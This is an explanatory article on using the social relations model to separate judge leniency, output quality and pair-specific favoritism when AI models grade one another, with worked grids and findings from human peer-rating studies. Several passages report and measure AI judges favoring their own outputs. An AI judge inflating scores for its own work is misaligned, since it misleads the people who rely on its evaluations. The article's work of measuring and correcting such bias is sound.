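# Round-robin ratings among AI judges and the social relations model

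## What it means for AI models to rate each other

An AI judge is a language model used to score, rank or choose between outputs, usually texts that other language models wrote. Sometimes each model in a group judges the work of the whole group, including its own. The ratings then form a square table in which every model is both a judge and an author. A high score can come from a lenient judge, from good work, or from a judge that favors its own work. Social psychologists have analyzed such tables for decades, because people in groups also rate each other. They use the social relations model, which splits each rating into a part due to the rater, a part due to the one being rated, and a part specific to the pair.

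Researchers mostly call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the judge as a function that takes one or more samples plus a context, such as a scoring guide, and returns a number, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale.

The most visible use of AI judges is the leaderboard. MT-Bench, a test of conversation, has 80 two-turn questions, and a judge marks each answer from 1 to 10. Developers can then use these scores to choose between candidate models. Judges also affect what models learn from, because they can label and generate data and supply rewards or feedback during training (*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025). A judge can also pick the best of several answers to the same question, which *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found consistently improves responses. *CyclicJudge*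 (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) calls AI judging the de facto standard for assessing open-ended work.

Having AI models rate each other is appealing partly because human graders are slow and many tasks have no usable answer key. In one extreme case, del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, gave AI agents a problem from an international competition in spacecraft trajectory design: planning a fleet of asteroid-mining ships. No attempt passed the official checker, so the official score could not be used to tell the models apart. Instead, experts wrote a list of 26 yes-or-no criteria for a good plan, and an AI judge applied it.

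None of this requires the judges to be contestants, but they often are, because people also want to compare the models they trust to judge. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, includes all three of its judges in its ranking.

Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) also make a case for deliberate overlap in *Agents-as-Peers*, arguing that fixed benchmarks go stale and leak into training data, and that any central judge brings its own scoring preferences. They had 12 models write 420 questions, answer all of them and grade one another's answers. As a check, they ran the same grading on 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which has known answers. The scores that models received from their peers correlated with their accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.54 for the scores they gave themselves.

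The worry about relying on a single judge is well founded. When Zhu and colleagues had five models grade one another on MT-Bench, three different models came first, depending on the judge. *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) had already raised this problem for subjective tasks such as creative writing and emotional intelligence. *EigenBench* (2025) applies mutual judging to a model's values, where reasonable judges may disagree about the right label and there is no answer key.

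### One score, three explanations

Suppose model A gives its own answer to a question 9 out of 10, two points above the overall average of 7. A may be a lenient judge that gives nearly every model a nine. The answer may be good enough that a fair judge would also give it a nine. Or A may favor its own work, and would have given the same answer a seven if another model had written it.

A judge one point harsher than average, an answer one point better than average and two points of favoritism could also produce the 9, as could infinitely many other combinations. Asking A to grade the answer a hundred more times would average out the random variation in its scores, but it wouldn't separate leniency, quality and favoritism, because all three affect every score.

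Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, poses much the same puzzle about people. In a team of four, A trusts B a great deal. This may be because everyone on the team trusts each other, because A is a trusting person, because B is trustworthy, or because A has a particular trust in B.

We can compare the nine with the scores A gives other models. If those are sixes, A seems to favor itself, but A's answers may be better than theirs. We can also compare the nine with the scores other judges give A's answer. If those are sevens, A again seems to favor itself, but it may be generous to everybody. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) sort most earlier research on self-favoritism into these two approaches, faulting the first for confusing bias with quality and the second for ignoring that some judges are more lenient.

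Psychologists had the same argument about people who think well of themselves. Kenny (2020), in *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception*, describes a 2004 analysis by Virginia Kwan and colleagues. Self-enhancement could mean that Kim thinks she is smarter than she thinks others are, or that she thinks she is smarter than others think she is. Both definitions are reasonable, but the first ignores how others see Kim and the second ignores how she sees others. Kenny therefore removes both from Kim's self-rating: how she generally sees others and how others generally see her.

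### The round-robin grid

Both corrections require a round-robin grid, a table in which each model has one row as a judge and one column as an author of rated outputs. The diagonal cells, where a model judges its own output, are the self cells. A grid of *n* models has *n* self cells and *n*(*n* − 1) other cells. The other cells make the corrections possible because they provide evidence of each judge's leniency and each author's standing that self-favoritism has not affected.

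Del Campo and colleagues published a small one. They took ten draft plans from each of four models and had every model grade all 40. These are the average scores out of 26, from the harshest judge at the top to the most lenient at the bottom, with the self cells in bold:

| Judge | Drafts by GPT-5 | Drafts by o3 | Drafts by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Drafts by Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | **10.75** | 13.19 | 14.00 | 10.83 |
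| o3 | 13.06 | **13.88** | 15.50 | 12.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.88 | 19.63 | **16.00** | 13.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.75 | 20.69 | 19.00 | **14.83** |

Gemini 3 Pro rated its own drafts higher than the other judges did, but by less than its general leniency would predict. It gave them 14.83, while the other three judges gave them 12.39 on average. Del Campo and colleagues report this 2.44-point gap as a measure of self-preference, and by that measure Gemini 3 Pro is the only one of the four models that favors itself. However, it scored the other models' drafts about 4.6 points higher than the remaining judges did (excluding each author's score for itself), and it gave its own drafts the lowest score of all. After adjusting for this leniency, Gemini 3 Pro marked itself down by about 2.2 points.

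GPT-5 scored its own drafts 5.48 points lower than its peers did. Most of that gap reflects general harshness rather than modesty, because GPT-5 also scored the other models' drafts about 4.2 points lower than the remaining judges did. With only ten drafts per model, I would not read much into the remaining difference of about 1.3 points.

A positive remainder also needs careful interpretation. In the grid of Zhu and colleagues, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers 8.02, tied for the highest score it gave, while the other four judges all ranked those answers last, with an average score of 6.91. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern consistent with self-preference, and they may be right. But Qwen gave all five models scores between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may have been unable to tell good answers from bad. Such a judge will overrate whichever model is weakest, which here was Qwen itself.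 Deciding between these explanations requires an external anchor, a measure of quality that does not come from the judges in the grid, such as human labels or checkable answers.

Many evaluations fill only part of a grid. A leaderboard with one judge fills a single row, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that the judge's errors then merge with real differences between the responses, and no statistic computed from that row can separate them. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) has four judges, but only one of them also wrote summaries, so only one cell shows how a judge rates its own work.

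The name "round robin" can mislead, because it has two common meanings. In psychology it is a design in which everyone in a group rates everyone else, and the grid takes its name from there. In sport it is a tournament in which every contestant meets every other, and some AI researchers use the term that way. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, for instance, describes a round-robin tournament in which models meet in pairs and a third-party model picks the winner of each match. The contestants in such a tournament rate nobody, so it has no self cells, and with a single judge it offers no way to compare one judge's habits with another's. (Zhu and colleagues use the term in yet another way, for rotating judges across questions to save money.)

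### The social relations model

The psychologists David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed the social relations model in the late 1970s and, as Kenny (2021) recalls, named it after a former Harvard department. They built it for groups whose members both rate and are rated. Ordinary analysis of variance, the standard way to split a table of numbers into row and column effects, does not suit such data. *Round robin analysis of variance* (Warner, 1980) explains that the table's diagonal is empty, because nobody is their own partner, and that how one person treats another tends to be related to how the other treats them. The mathematics does not require the members to be people. *Statistical analyses for round robin interaction data* (Gill and Swartz, 2001) mentions grooming among animals, firms that place executives on each other's boards, and journals that cite each other.

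The three parts of the social relations model provisionally match what we want to know about AI judges. The perceiver effect is how far a judge's scores for all others lie above or below the average, so a harsh judge has a low one. The target effect is how far the scores a model receives from all other judges lie above or below the average, and it serves as a proxy for quality. The relationship effect is what remains of one judge's score for one other model after subtracting the average, the perceiver effect and the target effect, and it would reflect any favoritism between particular models. For example, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* reports that GPT-4o-mini rated Qwen3-235B's summaries at least 13 points above the judges' consensus, while GPT-OSS-120b rated them at least 10 points below it.

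The match is inexact in places. A target effect measures what the judges agree on, so if they all like long answers, a long-winded model will have a high target effect. A relationship effect includes chance as well as favoritism unless, as Locke points out, researchers measure the same pair more than once.

Self-ratings are a fourth part of the analysis. The classic design leaves the diagonal blank, and Kenny treats self-perception as a separate kind of judgment from the perception of others. With AI judges, the diagonal is easy to fill and is often the part people care about most. The self term is what remains of a self-rating after subtracting the average and that model's own perceiver and target effects. For Gemini 3 Pro in the grid above, it is −2.2, meaning the model rated itself 2.2 points lower than those components predict. A positive self term is self-favoritism, though whether it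 is also a mistake depends on how good the work was.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted the full social relations model to AI judges, though several fit parts of it. Zhu and colleagues estimate how far each judge is from the panel's average. Margalit and colleagues test their ranking against a model with a severity term for each judge. Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimate how much judges favor themselves and their developers' other models, using human ratings as the reference point.

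## How the social relations model splits a grid of ratings

The social relations model treats every rating in a grid as a sum. When judge $i$ scores the work of author $j$, the score is

$$y_{ij} = m + a_i + b_j + r_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the average rating in the group, $a_i$ is judge $i$'s perceiver effect, $b_j$ is author $j$'s target effect and $r_{ij}$ is the relationship effect of judge $i$ toward author $j$. The error $e_{ij}$ is whatever would come out differently if the same judge rated the same author again. (Studies of behavior, as opposed to judgment, call $a$ and $b$ the actor and partner effects. The algebra is the same.)

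The equation has more unknowns than a small grid has ratings. Gill and Swartz (2005), in *Bayesian Analysis of Dyadic Data*, count $n^2 + n + 1$ unknowns for $n$ members, excluding the error. A group of six therefore has 43 unknowns (one average, six perceiver effects, six target effects and 30 relationship effects), but only 30 ratings if each cell has one. The problem is still solvable because the effects are deviations, which must sum to zero. Loncke, Eichelsheim and colleagues (2018), in *Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components*, apply this rule to the perceiver effects, to the target effects, and to the relationship effects for each rater and each person rated. In a group of six, these constraints remove 13 unknowns. That leaves 30, one for each rating, so there are no extra ratings from which to estimate the error.

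### Judges as draws from a population

The average $m$ is a fixed number. Every other term on the right-hand side is a random effect, meaning a draw from a population of possible effects whose mean is zero. Each kind of effect has its own variance, here $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$, $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. Kenny explains in *Mathematics of the SRM* that researchers using a random-effects model are interested more in these variances than in the effect of any one member. A large perceiver variance means that judges differ a lot in harshness. In *The Social Relations Model*, Back and Kenny (2010) call relationship variance "uniqueness" and target variance "consensus", because target variance is large only when the raters agree about who deserves high marks.

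This suits AI judges only partly, because people who compare them usually care about particular models and pick them by name. The formulas for individual effects still work, but the variances are harder to interpret. A perceiver variance from five leading models describes judges like those five, and adding one small, erratic model could change it a great deal. The basic social relations model also treats all members as interchangeable raters, as *Estimating the reliability of round-robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses* (2026) states explicitly. That assumption is less plausible for a grid that mixes the strongest commercial models with small open ones.

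The basic model also assumes that the parts add, so a harsh judge takes the same amount off every author's score. A judge that keeps all its scores within a narrow range, like the small Qwen judge in the grid of Zhu and colleagues, violates this assumption. The basic model further assumes that nearly all the effects are uncorrelated. If two judges from the same developer both overrate a third model from that developer, their relationship effects are correlated, which violates this second assumption.

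### The two reciprocities

Much of the model's interest comes from two exceptions to the no-correlation rule. A member's effects as rater and as target can be correlated, and so can the two ratings within a pair.

Generalized reciprocity is the correlation between members' perceiver effects $a_i$ and their target effects $b_i$. If the ratings measure liking, a positive value means that people who like others tend to be liked. Among AI judges, a negative value would mean that models whose work gets higher marks tend to grade more harshly.

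Dyadic reciprocity is the correlation between $r_{ij}$ and $r_{ji}$, the two relationship effects within a pair. In human groups, it captures cases where two people particularly like each other. Among AI judges, a positive value would mean that when one model rates another higher than their general tendencies predict, the other tends to do the same.

Generalized and dyadic reciprocity can differ a good deal in the same group. Koster, Leckie and colleagues (2019), in *Tutorial*, analyzed which colleagues 33 employees of a technology firm named as sources of advice. Generalized reciprocity was 0.34, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.21, so it is unclear whether employees who sought advice from many colleagues were also sought out by many. Dyadic reciprocity was 0.73, so if one employee went to another for advice, the other very probably sought advice in return.

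Reciprocity between AI judges may not involve any exchange, despite the name. A judge that grades unsigned text can't reward another model for rating it highly. Two models could still overrate each other because they learned from similar data and prefer the same kind of answer, which would produce the same correlation.

Generalized reciprocity also requires the same members in both roles. Koster and colleagues give a contest whose judges do not compete as an example that fails this requirement. A leaderboard with an outside panel of AI judges fails it too. Its ratings can show that some judges are harsh and some contestants are good, but nobody rates the judges, so they have no target effects to correlate with their harshness.

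### Why plain averages fail

When every judge rates the same targets, subtracting the grand mean from a judge's row mean measures its leniency. In a block design, which Malloy (2022) describes in *ARRMA*, the members of one group rate the members of another, so the perceiver effect is the row mean minus the grand mean.

In a round robin without self-ratings, each judge rates a different set of targets because it skips its own work. The judge who wrote the best work therefore rates a slightly weaker set than the others do, so its average rating comes out low and it looks harsher than it is. For the same reason, the judge who wrote the worst work looks too lenient.

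It is safer to leave the self-ratings out, correct for the missing cells, and then use the corrected effects to calculate the self term. Loncke and colleagues note that row and column means would be enough if the diagonal were filled in, because all judges would then have the same targets. But those means would include any self-favoritism. In a group of six, a model that gives itself three undeserved points raises its own row mean and column mean by half a point each, so it appears both more lenient and better than it is.

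The correction takes only a little algebra. Let $R_i$ be member $i$'s row mean, $C_i$ the same member's column mean and $M$ the grand mean, all without self cells. The target effects of the whole group add up to zero, so the target effects of everyone except $i$ add up to $-b_i$. Spread over the $n-1$ targets in the row, they shift the row mean by $-b_i/(n-1)$. The column mean shifts in the same way:

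$$R_i = M + a_i - \frac{b_i}{n-1}, \qquad C_i = M + b_i - \frac{a_i}{n-1}$$

Solving these two equations for the two unknowns gives

$$a_i = \frac{(n-1)^2}{n(n-2)}R_i + \frac{n-1}{n(n-2)}C_i - \frac{n-1}{n-2}M$$

For $b_i$, swap $R_i$ and $C_i$. Malloy and Loncke and colleagues print the same formulas.

The formula for leniency includes the column mean because judges don't rate themselves, and the column mean shows how the others rated the target each judge skipped. Its weight shrinks as the group grows, from 3/8 for four members to 11/120 for twelve. Most grids of AI judges are small enough for the correction to matter. In the four-model grid of del Campo and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's scores for the other models average 4.16 points above the grand mean. That average leaves out its own drafts, which got the lowest marks from the other judges, so the formula gives it a lower perceiver effect,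 3.45.

### A six-by-six grid worked by hand

Kenny publishes a small example in which six people, A to F, rate one another. The means in the margins can be calculated from the 30 ratings.

| Rater | A | B | C | D | E | F | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5.4 |
| B | 2 | – | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| C | 5 | 4 | – | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4.0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | – | 2 | 5 | 4.0 |
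| E | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | – | 3 | 3.0 |
| F | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 9 | – | 5.8 |
| **Column mean** | 3.4 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 | **4.1** |

With six members, the three weights are 25/24, 5/24 and 5/4. For member A, the row mean is 5.4, the column mean 3.4 and the grand mean 4.1:

$$a_A = \tfrac{25}{24}(5.4) + \tfrac{5}{24}(3.4) - \tfrac{5}{4}(4.1) = 5.625 + 0.708 - 5.125 = 1.208$$

$$b_A = \tfrac{25}{24}(3.4) + \tfrac{5}{24}(5.4) - \tfrac{5}{4}(4.1) = 3.542 + 1.125 - 5.125 = -0.458$$

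So A is a generous rater whom the others rate a little below average. The plain row average would have put A's generosity at 5.4 − 4.1 = 1.3. That is too high by 0.092, one fifth of 0.458, because A's five targets did not include A itself and so were slightly better than average.

The same steps give the effects for everyone:

| Member | Perceiver effect | Target effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.208 | −0.458 |
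| B | −1.625 | 0.375 |
| C | −0.167 | −0.333 |
| D | −0.208 | −0.542 |
| E | −1.083 | 0.083 |
| F | 1.875 | 0.875 |

C and D have the same row mean, 4.0, but slightly different perceiver effects, because the others rate C a little higher than D. B has the highest column mean, but F has the highest target effect, because F is the most generous rater in the group and F's column is the only one that doesn't include F's ratings.

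A relationship effect is what remains of a single rating. A gave B a 4, which is close to the grand mean and looks neutral. But A is generous and B is well regarded, so the prediction was 4.1 + 1.208 + 0.375 = 5.683. The rating falls short of it:

$$r_{AB} = 4 - 4.1 - 1.208 - 0.375 = -1.683$$

B gave A only a 2, but the relationship effect is almost exactly zero (−0.017). B is a harsh rater and A has a below-average target effect, which together predict a rating of about 2. From the raw ratings alone, a reader would guess that B was biased against A in particular and that A was indifferent to B.

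### From effects to variances

The six perceiver effects in the table have a variance of 1.772. This overstates how much the raters differ in generosity, because each effect comes from only five ratings. A may happen to have rated several targets it particularly liked, and five ratings are too few for that luck to cancel out, so part of it ends up in A's perceiver effect.

The overstatement depends on the size of the group. Kenny shows that if the same data came from groups of five, the variance of the effects would be 1.894, and for groups of four it would be about 2.11. The raters have not changed, so an estimate of how much they differ should not change either. The remedy is to forecast what the variance would be if each person rated infinitely many others. In the formula, $s_a^2$ is the variance of the estimated perceiver effects, $\hat\sigma_r^2$ the estimated relationship variance and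 $\hat\sigma_{rr'}$ the estimated covariance between the two relationship effects in a pair:

$$\hat\sigma_a^2 = s_a^2 - \frac{(n-1)\hat\sigma_r^2 + \hat\sigma_{rr'}}{n(n-2)}$$

The two relationship terms come from the 15 pairs in the grid. For each pair, add the two relationship effects and square the result. These squares total 30.4, and dividing by $n(n-3) = 18$ gives 1.689, an estimate of the variance plus the covariance. Then subtract the two effects in each pair instead of adding them. Those squares total 61.33, and dividing by $(n-1)(n-2) = 20$ gives 3.067, an estimate of the variance minus the covariance. It follows that the relationship variance is 2.378 and the covariance −0.689. (With three members the first divisor would be zero, which is why a round robin needs at least four.)

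The correction is (5 × 2.378 − 0.689)/24, or just under 0.467, which Kenny gives as 0.466. Subtracting 0.466 from 1.772 leaves a perceiver variance of 1.306. The calculations for groups of five and four also give 1.306.

The estimate is one number minus another, so it can be negative even though a true variance cannot. If the true variance is close to zero, the estimate will be negative about half the time. This happens in the grid Kenny uses, where the six target effects have a variance of only 0.306. The correction is the same as before because a column contains as many relationship effects as a row, and subtracting it gives −0.161. Researchers usually treat a negative estimate as zero.

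That zero means the grid holds no evidence that the group agrees about anyone. The column means run from 3.4 to 4.8, so anyone could rank the six members by them, but the differences are no larger than one would expect from individual likes and dislikes averaged over five raters. If a grid of AI judges gave this result, a leaderboard made from its column means would still rank the judges, but the ranking would mean little.

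With the target variance at zero, perceiver variance makes up about 35 percent of the total in this grid, and relationship variance, with error mixed in, about 65 percent. Dyadic reciprocity is −0.689/2.378, or −0.29. Generalized reciprocity cannot be calculated, because that would mean dividing by the square root of the target variance, which is zero. Even when all variances are positive, the corrected ones can be so small that a correlation comes out above 1 or below −1. Kenny suggests calculating correlations with perceiver or target effects only when those effects explain at least ten percent of the total variance.

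### One rating per cell

The worked example could not estimate the error $e_{ij}$ because it had only one rating per cell. A's rating of B fell 1.683 below the prediction, which may reflect a stable opinion of B or random error. Any value of the relationship effect $r_{AB}$ fits the data as long as $e_{AB}$ makes up the difference. Some papers leave out the error term. For example, *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* writes the equation with a grand mean, a perceiver effect, a target effect and a relationship effect, so the relationship effect includes the error.

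When each directed pair is measured more than once, what the measurements share is relationship and the rest is error. Kenny allows the same thing to be measured either at two times or in two ways.

In 2001, Gill and Swartz reanalyzed a conversation experiment in which eight people talked in pairs, and every pair met three times for about 12 to 15 minutes. The experimenters recorded what percentage of the time each person spoke. The relationship variance was 30.0 and the error variance was 146.1. If each pair had met only once, the two would have merged into a single figure of about 176. That figure could easily have been mistaken for evidence that people adapt strongly to particular partners, although only about a sixth of it reflects anything stable about the pair.

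Mixing relationship effects with error also distorts dyadic reciprocity. Within one conversation, the more one person talks, the less time remains for the other, so the errors had a strong negative covariance of −95.5. The covariance of the relationship effects was 4.1, with a standard error of about 20, so it was indistinguishable from zero. A study with one conversation per pair would have combined the two covariances and found a dyadic correlation of roughly −0.5. That correlation would have seemed to describe the relationships, but it would have come from two people sharing 15 minutes of talking time.

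With AI judges, what counts as error depends on what the researcher repeats. Having a judge score the same answer again shows how much its scores vary by chance. If the judge instead scores the same author's answers to new questions, the researcher can also see how much the result depended on the first question. Favoritism toward an author should appear in both cases. Each cell in del Campo and colleagues' grid is an average over ten drafts. Separate scores for those drafts would help separate relationship effects from error, but the published averages alone do not.

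### Ways of estimating the model

The calculations above use the method of moments, which means computing certain sums of squares from the data, setting them equal to the values the model predicts, and solving for the variances. This method doesn't require assumptions about the shape of the distributions, and for a complete grid it can be done in a spreadsheet.

Apart from negative variances, the method's main weakness is missing data. The simple effect formulas give no scores for a grid with even one empty cell. Loncke and colleagues studied Dutch families of four who rated the support they got from each other, and 22 percent of the families were missing at least one rating, which left only 362 complete families. AI judges also leave gaps, such as when they refuse a task or return something that is not a score. Gill and Swartz extended the method of moments to incomplete and uneven grids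 in their 2001 paper, but they found it practically impossible to derive standard errors for such grids and used simulated data sets instead.

Multilevel models treat each rating as belonging to a rater, a target and a pair at the same time, and estimate all the variances together. Researchers can add covariates, such as the length of each answer or whether judge and author come from the same developer, and test whether these account for some of the relationship variance. The version by Koster and colleagues also handles counts and yes-or-no responses, such as a judge's pass-or-fail marks. *A dynamic social relations model for clustered longitudinal dyadic data* (2023) covers ordered categories, such as a five-point scale, and grids collected repeatedly. Knight's *roundRobinR* (2026) provides a free package for the statistical language R that estimates the variances and both reciprocities.

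A Bayesian analysis adds a prior distribution for each unknown, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. It returns a range of plausible values for every effect and every variance. Variances cannot come out negative, since the prior excludes it. Gill and Swartz argue that it is suitable for small groups with few interactions, where methods that depend on large samples are doubtful, and that missing cells cause it no special difficulty. (The labels overlap in practice. Koster and colleagues fit their multilevel models with Bayesian methods.)

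In a small group, however, the prior can affect the results a lot. For the conversation experiment, Gill and Swartz compared the method of moments, maximum likelihood (which picks the values that make the observed data most probable) and a Bayesian analysis. They ran the Bayesian analysis with two prior guesses at the typical size of a variance, 70 and 40. They based the higher guess on the assumption that no one's talkativeness should shift the percentage by more than about 25 points. If 25 points are three standard deviations, the variance is about 70.

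| Variance | Method of moments | Maximum likelihood | Bayesian, guess of 70 | Bayesian, guess of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's own talkativeness (actor) | 92.0 | 84.2 | 129.4 | 116.2 |
| Effect on the other's talking (partner) | 40.9 | 40.7 | 76.2 | 62.3 |
| Relationship | 30.0 | 30.1 | 35.4 | 33.7 |
| Error | 146.1 | 146.0 | 146.2 | 142.2 |

The error variance barely changes, because it is estimated from three conversations for each of 28 pairs. The first two rows change a great deal, because eight people provide only seven independent comparisons for each of those variances. Even the method-of-moments estimate of 92.0 has a standard error of 56.4. A grid of eight AI judges would have the same problem even if they scored many thousands of outputs, because scoring more outputs does not increase the number of judges.

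The estimated effects of individual speakers changed much less from one method to another than the variances did. The most talkative person was estimated at 13.8 points above average using the maximum likelihood variances, and at 13.3 and 13.0 in the two Bayesian runs. A small grid can therefore give a fair idea of which of its members are harsh, even if the estimate of how much judges in general differ in harshness is very uncertain.

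## What round-robin studies of people have found

Eight people are too few to show how much raters in general differ in harshness, so psychologists run the same round robin in many small groups and pool the variances. Back and Kenny counted 193 published articles that had used the social relations model by 2009, enough to give a rough idea of how the variance in people's ratings usually divides.

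### Liking and personality

When people in a group rate how much they like each other, a typical split is 17 percent perceiver variance, 13 percent target variance, 38 percent relationship variance and 32 percent error. For ratings of personality traits, such as how outgoing or conscientious someone is, the split is 20, 15, 20 and 45 percent. Back and Kenny assembled each split from separate parts of a book Kenny published in 1994 and took the error figures from a 2001 paper, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight. Still, how much one person likes another clearly depends more on the particular pair than on how much the first person likes people in general or how well liked the second person is.

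Kenny's later figures look much higher. Kenny (2021) puts the relationship share at 57 percent for liking and 42 percent for traits. Most of the difference comes from the treatment of error. The later shares are fractions of a total that, as Kenny (2024) defines it in *Glossary*, includes only perceiver, target and relationship variance. Recalculating the 1994 figures on that basis brings the two sets close together:

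| Ratings of | Perceiver | Target | Relationship | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking, 1994 figures | 17% | 13% | 38% | 32% |
| Liking, 1994 figures without error | 25% | 19% | 56% | – |
| Traits, 1994 figures | 20% | 15% | 20% | 45% |
| Traits, 1994 figures without error | 36% | 27% | 36% | – |

The old and new relationship shares for liking now differ by one point. Those for traits still differ by six points, perhaps because the later figures come from a different selection of studies. Kenny's *Interpersonal Perception* (2022) draws on 26 studies of traits and 18 of liking.

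The trait shares also depend on how well the raters know each other. Among strangers, perceiver variance makes up 33 percent and target variance 20 percent. Among people who have known each other for a long time, the figures are 22 and 39 percent. Fifteen studies that followed the same people over time found no increase in agreement about a person, although the higher target share among long-time acquaintances suggests one. Kenny's best guess is that agreement rises quickly at the start of an acquaintance and hardly at all after that.

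Relationship variance can be the largest component even where one would expect raters to agree. In 2013, Meagher and Kenny asked active church members how much they saw each fellow member as a spiritual model to emulate. Kenny reports that the relationship explained 60 percent of the variance and the target 27 percent.

### Leadership and performance in teams

The variance in leadership ratings divides quite differently from the variance in liking. Koster and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which 140 university students and staff worked in groups of four on judgment and general-knowledge tasks. Afterwards, each person privately rated every group member's leadership on a scale from 1 to 5. The variance was 0.14 for the raters, 0.66 for the people rated and 0.58 for the pair, or about 10, 47 and 42 percent of the total. The pair figure includes error because each person rated each teammate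 only once. With error included in the pair figure in the same way, the 1994 split for liking is 17, 13 and 70 percent.

The people being rated seem to have shared their teammates' view of them. Each extra point in someone's self-rating went with 0.45 extra points from their teammates. Both reciprocity correlations were close to zero, so there was no sign of teammates trading favorable ratings.

One likely reason for the contrast is that all four members watched the same discussion and could easily notice who led it, while likability depends more on what each rater enjoys in other people. Results for other visible qualities fit this explanation. In the laboratory groups of *Explaining the longitudinal interplay of personality and social relationships in the laboratory*, target variance was 27 percent for both assertiveness and attractiveness, while relationship variance was 49 percent for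 liking. But shared evidence can't be the whole explanation, because according to Kenny, agreement depends surprisingly little on whether two people have seen the same behavior. Raters may also need a common idea of what they are looking for.

Even when a group agrees, it can be wrong about who is competent. In *Investigating contributors to performance evaluations in small groups*, Nikoleizig, Schmukle and colleagues (2021) put 164 German students who had never met into 41 groups of four for a NASA exercise. The students imagined that they had crash-landed on the moon, 200 miles from their mothership, and ranked 15 items by how much each would help them survive. They first did this alone, and the distance between each student's ranking and NASA's own gave a measure of competence that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Each group then agreed on a joint ranking, in a discussion lasting about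 15 minutes on average, and the members rated each other's performance.

More competent students got higher ratings, but speaking time and physical expressiveness (gestures and other movement) each mattered more than competence. Likability had an additional effect. Speaking time and expressiveness also swayed the trained observers who watched the recordings more than competence did, even though the observers knew NASA's solution. In an earlier study by Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues, which had a similar design, the correlation between solo competence and teammates' ratings was only 0.22. A high target variance for performance may therefore arise partly because everyone noticed who talked the most.

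In established workplaces, the particular pairing of rater and person rated matters more. In *What Do Self and Peer Ratings Really Measure?* (2004), Greguras, Robie and colleagues analyzed 29 organizational teams whose members rated their own and each other's performance to help people develop. Relationship variance was the largest part, followed by variance between the people rated and then variance between raters. *A Social Relations Analysis of Team Performance Ratings* (2007) reports the same order for 29 teams, along with high reciprocity on the interpersonal aspects of performance. Most earlier workplace studies could not have found this because each employee had a separate set of raters, so researchers could not tell a harsh rater from one with a low opinion of that employee.

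Colleagues have had time to form friendships and grudges, and each may deal with a different part of someone's job. A person may also cooperate better with some colleagues than with others, in which case the relationship effect is accurate. The ratings alone can't show which of these produced the effect.

Studies of student teams have had mixed results. Greguras and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Sullivan and Reno in which target variance averaged 42 percent across ratings of expected quiz performance, contribution to the group and liking. *Applying the social relations model to self and peer evaluations* covers 14 undergraduate teams and reports significant perceiver variance on every dimension of performance and significant target variance on most. By contrast, *Narcissism in Action*, a study of teams in escape rooms, found no significant target variance for "competent". The teams agreed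 about who was a good leader, but only in the second of two rounds of ratings. So the leadership result does not extend to every kind of competence. Whether it does probably depends on how much of the relevant ability the task reveals.

### Students grading each other's work

Peer grading is closer to AI judging, because the graders read a piece of work and need not know who wrote it. In *Unfolding the Network of Peer Grades*, Mignemi, Chen and Moustaki (2024) analyzed a biology course with 274 students, limiting the analysis to the 212 who completed at least three of the four assignments. About five randomly chosen classmates graded each piece of work on a scale from 1 to 7, and neither side knew the other's identity. In the paper's model, which is closely related to the social relations model, a grade depends on the quality of the work, the difficulty of the assignment and the grader.

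Students differed more in leniency than in average ability, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.23 points. The quality of individual pieces of work varied more than leniency, with a standard deviation of about 0.58, because the same student also did better on some assignments than on others. The scatter in a typical grader's marks was larger still, at about 0.79 points, and combines what the social relations model calls relationship effects and error.

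Mignemi and colleagues attribute 26.1 percent of the variance in grades to the grader, after allowing for the difficulty of the assignments. This figure roughly fits their other estimates if it measures only leniency and the total variance excludes the scatter. If the total includes the scatter, leniency would account for only about 11 percent.

Averaging five grades reduces both problems, leaving a typical error of about 0.16 points from the luck of drawing harsh or lenient graders and about 0.35 from the scatter. A complete round-robin grid reduces the leniency error further, because almost the same judges grade every author.

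There was no clear evidence that better students graded more harshly or more consistently. The correlation between ability and leniency, which corresponds to generalized reciprocity, was −0.10, with a 95 percent interval from −0.31 to 0.11. Lenient graders had much less scatter in their marks, with a correlation of −0.74 between leniency and scatter. This may be partly because the average grade was 5.4 out of 7, which left generous graders little room above it.

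A second data set suggests that leniency does not always matter so much. In an economics course in Oviedo, Spain, 108 students took part and ten classmates graded each piece of work. Allowing for differences in leniency did not improve the model's predictions of individual grades, but allowing some graders to be more erratic than others improved them a great deal.

Neither analysis used teachers' grades, so the model's "true score", like a target effect, measures only what the graders agree on.

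### What a perceiver effect is

Back and Kenny call the perceiver effect "leniency" when people rate liking and "judgmental bias" when they rate personality. Psychologists have since divided this effect into parts. The largest is positivity, a tendency to see other people as good or bad on every trait. A smaller part is acquiescence, a tendency to give high ratings whether or not the trait is desirable. Another part is specific to individual traits. For example, someone may expect most people to be friendly but unreliable.

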